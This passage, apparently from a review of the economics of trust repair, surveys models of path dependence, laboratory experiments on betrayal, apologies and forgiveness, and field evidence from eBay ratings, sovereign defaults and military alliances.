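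The partners may stop experimenting once they find a procedure that works, because new experiments risk new punishments. Chassang proves this for a case with two useful procedures of similar value, under certain conditions on costs and patience. Luck, such as which spare parts were in stock in the first weeks, determines which procedure they find first. Pairs that start out identical can therefore settle permanently into different routines, and some keep the worse one even though both sides know a better one exists. This is path dependence in the strict sense, and it can occur without a violation or any loss of goodwill.

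The result depends on the assumptions that the partners cannot pay each other and that the team cannot describe a useful procedure to the manager before using it.

### Searching for joint projects

Payments and equal information do not remove path dependence, as Angelucci and Orzach (2023) found in *Searching for Collaboration*. In their model, two firms look for joint projects in several areas, such as product lines. A project costs each firm c in every period. The first attempt reveals the project's total value, v, and in the simplest case all of it goes to one firm. The other firm will bear its cost only if it expects compensation, and no court can enforce that promise. In a single area, the firms can keep a project going only if what they would lose by splitting up is at least as large as that cost:

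δ/(1 − δ) × (v − 2c) ≥ c, or equivalently v ≥ c(1 + δ)/δ.

With c = 1 and δ = 1/3, a project can last on its own in the long run only if its value v is at least 4, although any project worth more than 2 covers its costs. A second project in another area can help, because a firm that breaks its promise about one also loses the other. A project worth 3.5 cannot last alone, but it can alongside one worth 4.5, since their average is 4. Firms may therefore return to a project they once passed over, after success elsewhere has made their promises more credible.

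Each additional project also gives the firms another promise they could break. In a later version, *Multi-Project Collaborations*, Angelucci and Orzach (2025) prove that moderately patient firms with many possible areas do best to start in only a few and expand if the early projects turn out well. If those projects are only fairly good, the partnership can stay too small permanently. The firms do not want to give up their existing projects to search elsewhere, and those projects are not valuable enough to support a search as well. An identical pair of firms with better luck may end up cooperating in every area.

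This explanation for starting small differs from the one in Joel Watson's earlier models, where partners begin with low stakes to find out whether they can trust each other. Angelucci and Orzach point out two testable differences. In Watson's models, cooperation either grows or collapses, while in theirs it can also shrink to a lower level and stay there. Greater patience strengthens the case for starting small in Watson's models but weakens it in Angelucci and Orzach's.

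Their example of shrinkage is the alliance that Ericsson and Cisco announced in 2015, with joint products and services for more than 180 countries. By mid-2017 it had produced only a handful of joint sales successes, and the companies cut it back to a few product combinations and existing service contracts. Analysts said sales staff tended to sell their own company's equipment first. From outside, it is hard to tell whether the alliance shrank because a breach damaged the companies' trust in each other or because the joint projects were never valuable enough to sustain it.

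### Apologies, compensation and voluntary penalties

Offenders often try to shorten a slow restart by apologising, paying compensation or accepting a penalty. Compensation can work even if the victim has no doubts about the offender's character. In the schedule for δ = 0.9, the offender loses 2.2 by starting again. A payment of 2.2 to the victim would deter the breach just as well, and the pair could then return to full stakes immediately. Compensation is also less wasteful, because the victim receives what the offender loses, whereas low stakes reduce both players' payoffs.

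If the victim does doubt the offender's character, the gesture also has to provide information about it. A VoxEU column on the economics of apologies states that an apology must be hard to make if it is to restore broken trust. Words that require no sacrifice are as easy for a cheat as for an honest partner who made a mistake, so by Bayes' rule they should not change the victim's belief. A penalty is informative if it hurts an unreliable partner more than a reliable one, relative to what each would gain from being trusted again.

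Suppose a penalty this month would restore full trust next month, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A reliable partner would then gain 2 a month for as long as the relationship lasts, which is worth 18 today. A partner who plans to cheat on the next order and disappear would gain 4 once, which is worth 3.6 today. Only the reliable partner would willingly pay a penalty between these two amounts. Low stakes can replace part of the penalty. If the victim restores trust only up to a stake of 0.44, the present value of the cheat's gain falls to 1.6, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter the cheat.

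Some gestures directly hurt an unreliable partner more than a reliable one. For example, a supplier that offers to let the buyer inspect every load loses little if its timber is good, but a lot if it meant to ship more unseasoned wood.

Victims will rarely get a perfect signal. The timber buyer's belief in the supplier fell from 0.90 to 0.26, and a single gesture could restore it to 0.90 only if a reliable supplier were 25 times as likely as an opportunist to make that gesture. If reliable suppliers always made it and opportunists did so one time in ten, the belief would rise to 0.78, and the buyer would have to receive good loads before it returned to 0.90.

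A penalty that a court imposes on every violator can deter breaches, but paying it reveals nothing about character because the violator has no choice. Laws that stop courts from treating an apology as evidence against the person who made it can also make voluntary apologies less informative. In the signalling model of *Why do apology laws fail* (2021), such laws can lead to more settlements, but they also encourage insincere apologies, which injured parties then reject. Which effect is larger depends on the relationship and the dispute. People seem to judge apologies partly by their cost. Szanton et al. (2025) cite studies in which costly apologies seemed more sincere and less costly ones sometimes provoked retaliation.

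### A simulation of betrayal and repair

Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated a victim who could switch partners. In each of 200 rounds, a computer agent chose one of four partners and invested between 0 and 5 units. Each unit earned 0.5 if the partner cooperated and lost 1 if the partner defected, on top of a fixed payoff of 10. One partner started as a trusting cooperator, cooperating 95 per cent of the time. After round 80 it became a hostile exploiter, cooperating 10 per cent of the time, and after round 120 it became a trusting cooperator again.

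The agent estimated each partner's character from its behaviour. It also had a simple emotion mechanism, which tracked how well it had been predicting each partner and made it act more decisively towards the predictable ones. Shah and Pashea ran the agent 20 times with each of five versions of this mechanism and 20 times without it.

| | With the emotion mechanism | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repair rounds in which the agent chose the former betrayer | 53–68% | 59% |
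| Late payoffs compared with payoffs before the betrayal | 99–106% | 104% |

The agent without the mechanism did about as well as the others, so these runs give no evidence that the mechanism helps repair relationships.

The payoffs are a poor measure of an agent's relationship with the partner that once betrayed it, because they could recover almost completely even if the agent never went back. An agent that never invested again would still earn 10 a round, which is 82 per cent of the expected payoff from investing fully in a trusting cooperator. If it switched to a partner who cooperated 90 per cent of the time, it would earn 97 per cent of that payoff.

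Partner choice is a better measure, but it is hard to interpret. The agent clearly favoured the former betrayer again, since an even split among four partners would be 25 per cent. Without the share from before the betrayal, we cannot tell whether the agent chose it as often as before. The averages also include runs in which the agent did not re-engage with the former betrayer, which in some versions were up to four of the 20 runs.

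The simulation tests only the victim's side of the repair. The program made the betrayer trustworthy again on a fixed schedule, without an apology, a penalty or any reason to reform. An offender who had to choose whether to reform might have given up while the agent was still investing elsewhere.

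## Laboratory experiments on breach and recovery

In many laboratory experiments, people play for money with a partner who betrays them and then reforms on a fixed schedule. Because everyone faces the same breach, researchers can compare how far cooperation falls and how fast it returns, but they learn little about how offenders would choose to behave.

### Selfish acts and lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return. The experimenters had secretly fixed these choices so that the partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Before rounds 1 and 2, half of the participants also received notes falsely promising to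 return $12. Before round 3, another note could contain a promise, an apology, both or neither.

Trust here is the share of participants who passed the money. The table shows approximate shares, reconstructed from the average earnings and treatment effects that Schweitzer and colleagues report. The last row is their statistical model's projection for a game that went on indefinitely.

| Round | Fair returns seen so far | No lies, no message | No lies, then a promise | Lies, no further message | Lies, then a promise |
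|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 15% | 73% | 15% | 22% |
| 4 | 1 | 54% | 89% | 39% | 51% |
| 5 | 2 | 75% | 90% | 45% | 56% |
| 6 | 3 | 83% | 90% | 47% | 57% |
| Projected | Many | 89% | 90% | 52% | 60% |

Among participants who received no messages, roughly three quarters passed the money in round 1 and about one in eight in round 2, after the first betrayal. After two or three fair returns, this group passed as often as it had in round 1. Lies kept trust higher at first, with about 95 per cent of deceived participants passing in round 1 and nearly half in round 2. By round 3, however, they were as wary as the others, and fewer than half of them passed even after three fair returns.

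Schweitzer and colleagues found that the same selfish acts damage trust more, for at least several rounds, when lies accompany them. They also conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but their experiment was too short to show this. By round 6 participants had seen only three fair returns, and round 7 is weak evidence about recovery because everyone knew it was the last. The projected long-run gap of 37 points between deceived and undeceived participants comes from a curve fitted to a handful of rounds, and its standard error is 17 points.

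The undeceived group's behaviour may also overstate how far their trust recovered. In a survey after the last round, they rated the partner's trustworthiness at an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though the partner had made five fair returns. Deceived participants gave an average rating of 2.2. A participant can pass the money because recent returns have been good and still think poorly of the partner.

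The design also favoured recovery, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge. Even participants who kept the money learned after every round what their partner would have returned. In an ordinary trust game, a first mover who keeps the money does not find this out. The experiment therefore removed one of the main ways distrust can become permanent.

### Promises and apologies

Among participants who had not heard lies, a promise to return $9 in every round raised passing in round 3 from 15 to 73 per cent, although in theory words that require no sacrifice should not restore trust. The advantage shrank to 7 percentage points by round 6, because by then the partner's conduct had led most participants who received no promise to pass as well. The promise thus sped up recovery without changing the level it reached. After two lies, the same promise raised passing in round 3 by only about 7 percentage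 points.

The apology did much less, raising passing in round 3 by an insignificant 6 points. It admitted fault and expressed regret but offered no explanation or compensation. This comparison is weakened because Schweitzer and colleagues ran the two apology-only groups later than the rest. The undeceived apology-only group was less trusting from the start. About 32 per cent passed in the first two rounds, against 45 to 58 per cent in the other undeceived groups, although all four had been treated identically until then.

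Other experiments suggest that an apology's effect depends on what the offender admits and what else they offer. Schweitzer and colleagues cite work by Kim and co-authors in which people judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologising worked better than denial when the accusation was incompetence, but denial worked better when it was dishonesty, perhaps because an apology then confirmed that the act was deliberate. Schweitzer and colleagues also cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which apologies and offers of penance helped to restore cooperation. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, tested apologies and promises separately in another trust game and found that the effect of an apology depended significantly on whether a promise came with it. Schweitzer and colleagues found no significant interaction between apologies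 and promises.

In most of this work, the experimenter writes the apology. Schniter and Sheremeta (2012), in *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, instead let the second movers in a trust game make their own promises, break them, and then send a message before a surprise second game. This is closer to real life, but people who choose to apologise may differ from those who don't, which makes the effect of the apology harder to separate from the character of the sender.

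### Early and late breaches

The breach in *Promises and lies* came at the start, before the partner had done anything to earn trust. Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, varied the timing of the breach in two prisoner's dilemma experiments with 138 and 108 students. A programmed partner defected in rounds 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. It cooperated in every other round, including the 30 after the breach, whatever the participant did. Participants were told when ten rounds remained. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices in those last ten rounds.

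| When the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Cooperation dropped right after each breach, then settled at a stable level within about five rounds. After a late breach, that level was about as high as with a partner who had never defected, but after an immediate breach, it was still roughly 20 points lower even after some 20 to 30 good rounds.

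The late betrayer's longer record of good behaviour explains little of the difference. By the start of the last ten rounds, the partner who breached immediately had cooperated 20 times and the partner who breached late had cooperated 30 times, and each had defected twice. The beta formula, which estimates the chance of further cooperation from counts of good and bad acts, gives 0.88 for the first partner and 0.91 for the second. People evidently gave the first two rounds far more weight than a simple count would.

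The averages also obscure large differences among participants. After an immediate breach, individual cooperation rates in the last ten rounds had standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.45, close to the largest possible for such averages. These values imply that at least seven in ten of these participants cooperated in either eight or more of the ten rounds or two or fewer. Most victims therefore either recovered almost completely or hardly cooperated at all, as one would expect if each person had a tipping point.

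Distrust is only one possible reason why some participants never resumed cooperating. The programmed partner did not retaliate, so participants who kept defecting earned more than they would have by cooperating. Victims of an immediate breach were more likely to defect early on and so discover that they could exploit the partner safely, which participants who had cooperated from the start might never have learned. Using a partner that answered defection with defection would help separate lasting distrust from opportunism.

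Still, participants' ratings of the partner support distrust as at least part of the explanation. In the second experiment, anger faded over the 20 rounds after the breach, but people betrayed at the start still rated the partner lower than those whose partner had never defected (4.8 against 5.4 out of 7). Ratings of the partner taken straight after the breach statistically accounted for the effect of timing on later cooperation, but anger did not. In the first experiment, even participants betrayed late, whose cooperation recovered fully to 92 per cent, rated the partner's trustworthiness at only 5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those never betrayed.

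Lount and colleagues also report that a breach left hidden distrust that appeared in the final round, when cooperation could no longer bring any future benefit. In the first experiment, 62 per cent of unbetrayed participants cooperated in that round, against 53 per cent after an immediate breach and 49 per cent after a late one. The difference was not significant in either experiment alone. Pooling the two gave p = 0.04 on a one-sided test, or about 0.08 on a two-sided test. Lount and colleagues had not predicted the effect, so the evidence for it is weak.

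Earlier experiments differ on whether early or late breaches do more harm. Lount and colleagues cite one by Komorita and Mechling in which cooperation returned more slowly after early breaches, and one by Bottom and co-authors in which a breach in rounds 15 and 16 did more harm than one in rounds 5 and 6. The second result is compatible with the finding about the first two rounds, because the partners in Bottom's experiment always began by cooperating. It leaves open whether, after a good start, a later breach does more or less harm than an earlier one.

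### Leniency and forgiveness under noise

When actions can go wrong by accident, a single defection is weaker evidence about a partner. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people respond to this uncertainty, using 384 subjects who played the prisoner's dilemma with one another instead of with a program. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After every round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

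The table covers the last four games of each session. Leniency is how often players kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often players who had stopped cooperating in response to a defection resumed in the next round. The last column gives the combined estimated share of players using grim trigger or a delayed version of it, which defects forever after two or three bad rounds in a row.

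| Benefit to partner | Chance of error | Leniency | Forgiveness | Grim or delayed grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 29% | 15% | 26% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 63% | 18% | 53% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 67% | 33% | 37% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 12% |
| 8 | None | 42% | 19% | 31% |

Subjects were more lenient when errors were possible. With a benefit of 8, leniency rose from 42 per cent without errors to 66 or 77 per cent with them, depending on the error rate, and many subjects said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that leniency was higher at the lower error rate, where a defection is more likely to be deliberate. Leniency was lowest with the smallest benefit (17 per cent in their text, but 29 per cent in their table). Permanent defection was the only equilibrium in that treatment, so subjects had little to gain by overlooking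 a defection.

In the noisy treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies also tolerated a first defection, and many of them tried to return to cooperation after punishing. Few players used plain tit for tat. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and co-authors in 2016, and records it as successful.

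A survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette finds the same shift across several laboratories. When players can see each other's actions without error, three simple strategies (permanent defection, grim trigger and tit for tat) account for most play in 15 of 17 treatments. When they see only noisy public signals, the average share of more complex strategies that begin by cooperating rises from about 15 to 51 per cent, and plain grim trigger almost disappears. Permanent punishment persists, however, because the complex group includes the delayed versions of grim trigger. In the treatment with a benefit of 4, nearly half of the subjects used these versions.

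Explaining accidents can matter as much as forgiving them. The survey describes an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder in which the experimenters sometimes replaced a player's payoff with the one for being cheated. Players cooperated 68 per cent of the time if they found out afterwards which bad payoffs were artificial, and 21 per cent if they did not. Only 16 people took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

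In another experiment covered by the survey, Embrey and co-authors tested whether players avoid punishments that both would rather cancel. They added a medium level of effort to a joint project, so that a renegotiation-proof agreement could sustain at most medium effort instead of high effort. Subjects rarely chose medium effort, but when the theory predicted short punishments, players who cooperated used more forgiving strategies. The threat of renegotiation seems to affect how long people punish more than how much they try to cooperate.

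### Does trust fall faster than it grows?

The claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create owes much to Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, an article about public distrust of those who manage risks such as nuclear power. The data came from a questionnaire that Slovic (1998) describes in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. Respondents read 45 news events about a fictitious nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its management. They rated bad news as having a much larger effect than good news.

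These ratings cannot support the 3:1 ratio that Pant and Yu build into their model. Respondents judged each event on its own, so the survey did not track anyone's trust as it fell and recovered. Nobody risked money or dealt with the managers again. The imbalance also depends on the events chosen, because an accident at a nuclear plant is a bigger event than a good inspection report. Comparing the rates at which trust falls and recovers would require good and bad acts of similar size, as in the model.

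Prior attitudes explain part of the imbalance. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, which found evidence that people's existing trust in an industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. British respondents to a questionnaire about genetically modified food also reacted more to bad news than to good, but the pattern largely fitted a tendency to accept news that agreed with their existing beliefs. If so, bad news might harm a trusted partner less than the asymmetry principle predicts, and good news might help a distrusted partner less.

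*Promises and lies* allows a rough behavioural estimate of the ratio of loss to recovery. Without lies or later messages, two selfish acts cut the share of participants who passed money by about 31 percentage points each, and the next three fair returns raised it by about 23 points each, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. With lies, each betrayal cut the share by about 40 points and each fair return raised it by about 11, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. The model's ratio lies between the two, but the same people in the same game did not show a single ratio. These figures do not directly measure the model's trust variable, because the share who pass money can change abruptly when participants' confidence crosses a threshold.

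The difference between the two ratios fits the view that the asymmetry comes from how informative each act is. A selfish act after silence could be a misjudgement or a test of the partner, but one after a promise to share is much harder to excuse. This difference does not rule out a separate bias towards bad news, because the experiment did not measure how informative participants thought each act was.

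### Star ratings without a history

Outside the laboratory, people often know a new partner only by a score. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2018) tests how much such a score matters when nobody knows what it stands for. In a web experiment, participants could keep 10 cents or give it up so that a stranger received 20. The experimenters told some participants that the stranger had earned one, three or five stars in an earlier test. They did not describe the test, which they had made up.

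A one-star rating reduced cooperation by about 29 percentage points compared with no rating, while three-star and five-star ratings made no detectable difference. With 80 to 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of 10 points, but the loss from one star was clearly larger than any gain from five. If ratings in lasting relationships worked this way, an offender would only need to raise a bad score to an average one to be treated normally.

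When Capraro and colleagues let participants choose among several partners with different ratings, people tended to pick the one with the highest rating. A three-star trader might therefore lose most of their business to five-star traders, even if everyone who deals with them treats them fairly.

Cooperation rose only when another participant could use the rating to choose a partner for a further game. People cooperated no more when they knew only that their partner would rate them, or when a good rating might lead the experimenters to invite them to another study. Defectors also received higher ratings from fellow defectors, who gave them an average of 2.8 stars, than from cooperators, who gave them 1.5. In a community with many cheats, a breach may therefore lower a person's rating less.

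These were one-off games with no chance to improve a rating, and 41 per cent of the people who began the studies failed the comprehension questions and took no further part. The results show how strangers react to a bad rating, but not how long the reaction lasts after the rating improves.

### Too few rounds to identify hysteresis

Fudenberg and colleagues' games lasted about eight rounds on average, so the researchers could not distinguish players who would forgive after six rounds from those who never would. Their estimates count both as grim. The shares in the last column of the noise table are therefore upper limits on permanent punishment among the strategies they considered. Lount and colleagues' 30 good rounds come closest to testing the effect of perfect behaviour for ever, but a level that looks stable for 25 rounds could still be rising too slowly to notice.

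In round 6 of *Promises and lies*, the deceived participants were about 36 points behind the undeceived group. If that gap closed by 3 per cent a round, the rate at which damage fades in Pant and Yu's model, it would still be 31 points after five more rounds and 20 points after twenty. With about 30 people in each group, the gap has a standard error of roughly 11 points, so even twenty extra rounds would barely be enough to distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent loss.

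Long sessions tire people, and games that end at random are often short. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a partial solution, which Fréchette and Yuksel introduced. Subjects play in blocks with a fixed number of rounds and learn only at the end of a block whether the game ended partway through. They earn money only for the rounds before that point, but they have reason to take every round seriously because they don't know when it comes. Researchers can then follow a punishment through the whole block, even when the game ended after a few rounds.

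## Evidence from markets, lending and alliances

Trading sites, banks and governments keep records for decades, so researchers can follow the aftermath of a real violation for much longer than a laboratory session lasts. But nobody assigns these violations at random. Sellers, borrowers and allies often break their word because they are already in trouble, and they might have lost partners because of that trouble even if they had kept their word.

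### A seller's first negative rating

On the auction site eBay, buyers can leave public feedback about sellers. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) used a panel of seller histories to compare sales before and after the first negative rating. Weekly sales growth dropped from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent. Over ten weeks, a seller starting at 100 sales a week would grow to 163 at the first rate but fall to 43 at the second.

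Later negative ratings had much less impact. Simple counting would not predict this, because under the beta formula the first two bad ratings after 100 good ones each lower the estimate by just under one percentage point. The pattern fits better if buyers are updating a belief about the seller's hidden character. In the timber example, the first bad load destroys most of the buyer's belief that the supplier is reliable, so a second cannot lower it by as much.

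Later negative ratings also arrived 25 per cent faster than the first. If sales and the error rate had stayed constant, the second would have taken as long on average as the first, so something probably changed. Sellers may have taken less care once they had less reputation to protect, or buyers may have complained more readily about a seller who already had a complaint. The main rival explanation is that the trouble began before the first negative rating. A seller who is short of money or planning to quit may neglect orders and list fewer goods, which would reduce sales even without feedback.

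Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. This is consistent with bad ratings driving sellers out, but also with sellers deciding to leave and then no longer caring about their ratings.

Recovery is also hard to measure when sellers leave the market. Suppose 100 sellers with equal sales each receive a first negative rating, after which 40 quit and 60 regain their old sales. The average remaining seller has recovered fully, but the original group has lost 40 per cent of its sales.

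### Customers who leave at once and drift back

A firm can lose customers for years over something it did not do. In 1986, news reports alleged that Audi cars in the United States accelerated by themselves. By around 1989 it was clear that driver mistakes had caused most of the incidents, yet Audi's American sales took 15 years to return to their 1985 level. Fujiwara-Greve, Greve and Jonsson (2016), in *Asymmetry of Customer Loss and Recovery Under Endogenous Partnerships*, point out that people replace their cars about every eight years, so a typical owner would have chosen a new car nearly twice in that time. However, Audi's history alone is weak evidence about how long buyers remember such reports, because its models and competitors also changed.

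Their model explains slow recovery without assuming lasting distrust. Customers choose which firm to rely on, as in the trust game. Every firm makes an effort, but a firm still sometimes gets a bad signal, which only its own customers see. Some of them leave, pick another firm at random and stay there until something goes wrong. They may later return to the firm they left.

Suppose ten firms share a market equally. Each period one firm gets a bad signal and loses half its customers, who spread evenly over the other nine. The first firm to get one drops from 10 to 5 per cent of the market at once. In the next period another firm loses about 5 per cent of the market, but only a ninth of those customers, or about 0.6 per cent of the market, go to the first firm. At that rate, the first firm needs about nine periods to regain its old share, even if it gets no more bad signals.

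Recovery here is slow, but the state variable is where customers currently buy, so a long slump in sales is poor evidence that they have long memories. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues note that if customers could not change partners, an ordinary repeated game would give no clear reason for slow recovery.

In data from PPM, the Swedish premium pension agency, consumers quickly withdrew from a seller with a bad image and returned slowly, although it had performed no worse than its rivals. Poor performance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but inertia remains plausible, because people who are content with a new provider have little reason to reconsider the old one.

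### How soon defaulters can borrow again

A government defaults on its debt when it misses payments or asks creditors to accept worse terms than it promised. Courts can rarely force it to pay, so many economists have argued that governments repay to protect their access to credit. But much of the evidence suggested that lenders forgave defaults quickly. Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris (2011), in *Sovereign borrowing by developing countries*, examined government bonds and syndicated bank loans from 1980 to 2000. The number of past defaults did not affect a country's chance of borrowing, and a quickly resolved default did not significantly reduce it.

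Estimates of the delay depend on the definition of access. Dias, Richmond and Westfahl (2024), in *Duration of Capital Market Exclusion*, give the example of a country that borrows $5 billion and repays $5 billion in the same year. The country has regained access if access means getting new loans, but not if it means increasing its total debt. They found that access can return immediately under loose definitions and take several years under strict ones.

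The table compares medians from three other studies. *Regaining Market Access* (Richmond and Dias, 2007) covers Latin America from 1980 to 2005. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2011) uses 67 debt restructurings, which are agreements that replace old debt with new. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) uses 54,881 loans and bonds that 120 developing and emerging countries took out between 1970 and 2020.

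| Study | Start of the wait | What ends it | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond and Dias | Settlement | Partial access | 1 year |
| Richmond and Dias | Settlement | Full access | 4 years |
| Cruces and Trebesch | Restructuring | Partial access | 3 years |
| Graf von Luckner and Horn | Default | New borrowing and a rise in total private debt | 3 years |
| Graf von Luckner and Horn | Default | More credit from any one private lender | 9 months |
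| Graf von Luckner and Horn | Default | A new international bond | Over 10 years |

Several banks lent to Ecuador throughout the period from its 1999 default to 2005, including some that had no previous loans to it. Earlier studies treated the country as shut out of credit because they looked at totals, and until 2005 it repaid private lenders more than it borrowed from them. More than three quarters of the defaulters in Graf von Luckner and Horn's data found new credit before they had settled with their old creditors.

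### Do lenders remember the size of the loss?

Cruces and Trebesch argue that earlier studies found little punishment because they treated all defaults alike. They estimated the creditors' loss, or haircut, in 180 restructurings between 1970 and 2010. The average haircut was 37 per cent, as when a government replaces payments worth $100 today with payments worth $63. Half of the haircuts were below 23 per cent or above 53 per cent.

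They measured borrowing costs by the interest that a government's bonds paid above US Treasury bonds. They followed 47 countries monthly from 1993 to 2010, including 23 that had restructured. When they recorded only whether a country had restructured, the extra cost was about 2.6 percentage points in the first year and 1.5 in the second, and was not significant after that. The size of the haircut mattered for longer. The table shows how much a haircut larger by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) added to the interest rate in two of their models. The fuller model accounts for economic and political conditions and for any effect of restructuring that does not depend on the size of the haircut.

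| Years since restructuring | Simpler model, percentage points | Fuller model, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| 2 | 1.04 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.68 (not significant) |
| 4–5 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 6–7 | 0.18 (not significant) | 1.61 |

In both models, larger losses are associated with higher borrowing costs four or five years later. The effect fades over time in the simpler model, as expected if lenders gradually forget, but in the fuller model it is undetectable at first and then grows. The estimates cover only 27 restructurings and stop after seven years, so they cannot show whether the effect ends.

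Larger haircuts also went with longer exclusion. Countries with haircuts below 30 per cent regained partial access after 2.3 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those with haircuts above 30 per cent. More than half of the countries with haircuts above 60 per cent were probably still excluded after ten years. After adjusting for economic conditions, Cruces and Trebesch found that a haircut 30 percentage points larger roughly halved a country's chance of regaining access in any given year.

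Another possible explanation is that the countries in the worst condition imposed the largest losses. Restructurings that involved highly indebted poor countries or donor funding had an average haircut of 87 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the rest. Cruces and Trebesch still found the exclusion result when they left out the highly indebted poor countries. But their exclusion model, unlike their interest rate model, could not control for every fixed difference between countries. They say they cannot tell whether the patterns reflect punishment, reputation or neither.

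They also used only restructurings that were not followed by another within four years. This comes closer to the test of permanently perfect behaviour, but it selects countries partly by their later conduct. Many defaulters soon give lenders a new reason to distrust them. In *Sovereign haircuts*, Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues counted 327 restructurings in 205 spells of default since 1815, or about 1.6 per spell.

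### Which lenders come back

A country can regain access to some credit soon after a default and still lose many of its lenders. Graf von Luckner and Horn found that more than half of a country's private foreign creditors never lent to it again after a default. The number holding its debt fell by half within about five years. The remaining credit came increasingly from lenders that specialised in risky governments. After Brazil defaulted in 1982, it took until the early 2000s to attract lenders as cautious as those it had before.

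The estimated effect of default on the amount of credit depends heavily on the comparison. With no adjustments, countries appear to borrow about 39 per cent more after a default, partly because only countries that borrow can default. Graf von Luckner and Horn's strictest comparison was between each lender's treatment of the defaulter and of its other clients in the same year, allowing for its usual lending to each. New credit was 53 per cent lower after default on that measure.

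The year-by-year estimates suggest that lending by individual creditors recovers sooner after a default than total credit to the country. New credit fell by about 30 per cent in the year of default and by more than 80 per cent around the fourth year. Lending by individual creditors then began to recover, and the remaining gap soon became statistically insignificant. Total new credit to the country, however, was still about 75 per cent below its old level after ten years. Graf von Luckner and Horn suggest that surviving relationships recovered while few new lenders arrived, though worldwide changes in credit may explain part of the difference. A violator can thus repair an existing relationship while its wider reputation still limits its opportunities.

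Lenders that did make loans charged the same borrower only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more in the third to fifth years. The data include only loans that both sides accepted, so this increase may understate the damage. Some governments may have refused expensive offers, and some lenders may not have offered loans at all.

Specialist lenders who tolerate more risk may prevent a permanent loss of trust, because a government that borrows from them and repays gives more cautious lenders a reason to return. In Graf von Luckner and Horn's model, each lender requires a minimum reputation, and some will lend to a government with even the lowest. Total exclusion is impossible in the model's equilibrium because a government with no debt could not default, so its reputation would be perfect and lenders would want to return.

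Comparing loans by the same bank in the same year controls for trouble at the bank, but not for trouble in the borrowing country. Credit showed no unusual trend before the defaults, which is evidence against a long decline as the cause. A sudden recession could still cause both the default and the fall in lending. Lending might also fall because the government chooses to borrow less or has legal difficulties. Dias and colleagues describe how American courts stopped Argentina from paying other investors until it had paid those who had rejected its restructuring after the 2001 default. A country in that position may struggle to borrow even from lenders who have forgiven it.

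### States that break alliances

Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, used records of military alliance treaties from 1816 to 2000 to measure states' histories of keeping agreements. States with a reputation for upholding them were significantly more likely to join later alliances. Gibler's 2008 study examined the reputations of leaders instead of states. According to the summary in *Previous commitments & future promises*, leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances.

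How long the harm should last depends on whether partners distrust the leader or the state. A new leader can start afresh if partners distrusted only the predecessor, but inherits the distrust if it was directed at the state, much as newcomers inherit a group's reputation.

A state may also break a treaty because it has become weak, its interests have shifted or a new government wants different allies. Any of these could leave it with fewer alliances later, even if nobody held the breach against it. Observed breaches are also an unrepresentative sample. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites research showing that most states honour their commitments when called upon. But if enemies avoid attacking states with dependable allies, the most dependable commitments are the least likely to be tested.

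LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How international reputation matters*, doubt that partners treat every breach alike. They argue that a violation is informative only if it separates reliable states from unreliable ones, and even reliable states may default on their alliances when many others are doing so. They found that states were more likely to form new alliances with those that had broken commitments at such times than with those that had done so when defaults were less common.

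Under Bayes' rule, a breach can damage a state's reputation much more in easy times than in hard times. Suppose a potential ally is 80 per cent sure that a state is reliable. In easy times, reliable states break 5 per cent of their commitments and unreliable ones 25 per cent, so a breach lowers the ally's confidence to 44 per cent. In hard times, the rates are 40 and 60 per cent, so a breach lowers it only to 73 per cent.

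LeVeck and Narang's result is evidence against a rule of punishing every breach equally, but it is consistent with potential allies avoiding a state because it is weak. A state that defaults while others are coping may have worse problems than they do.

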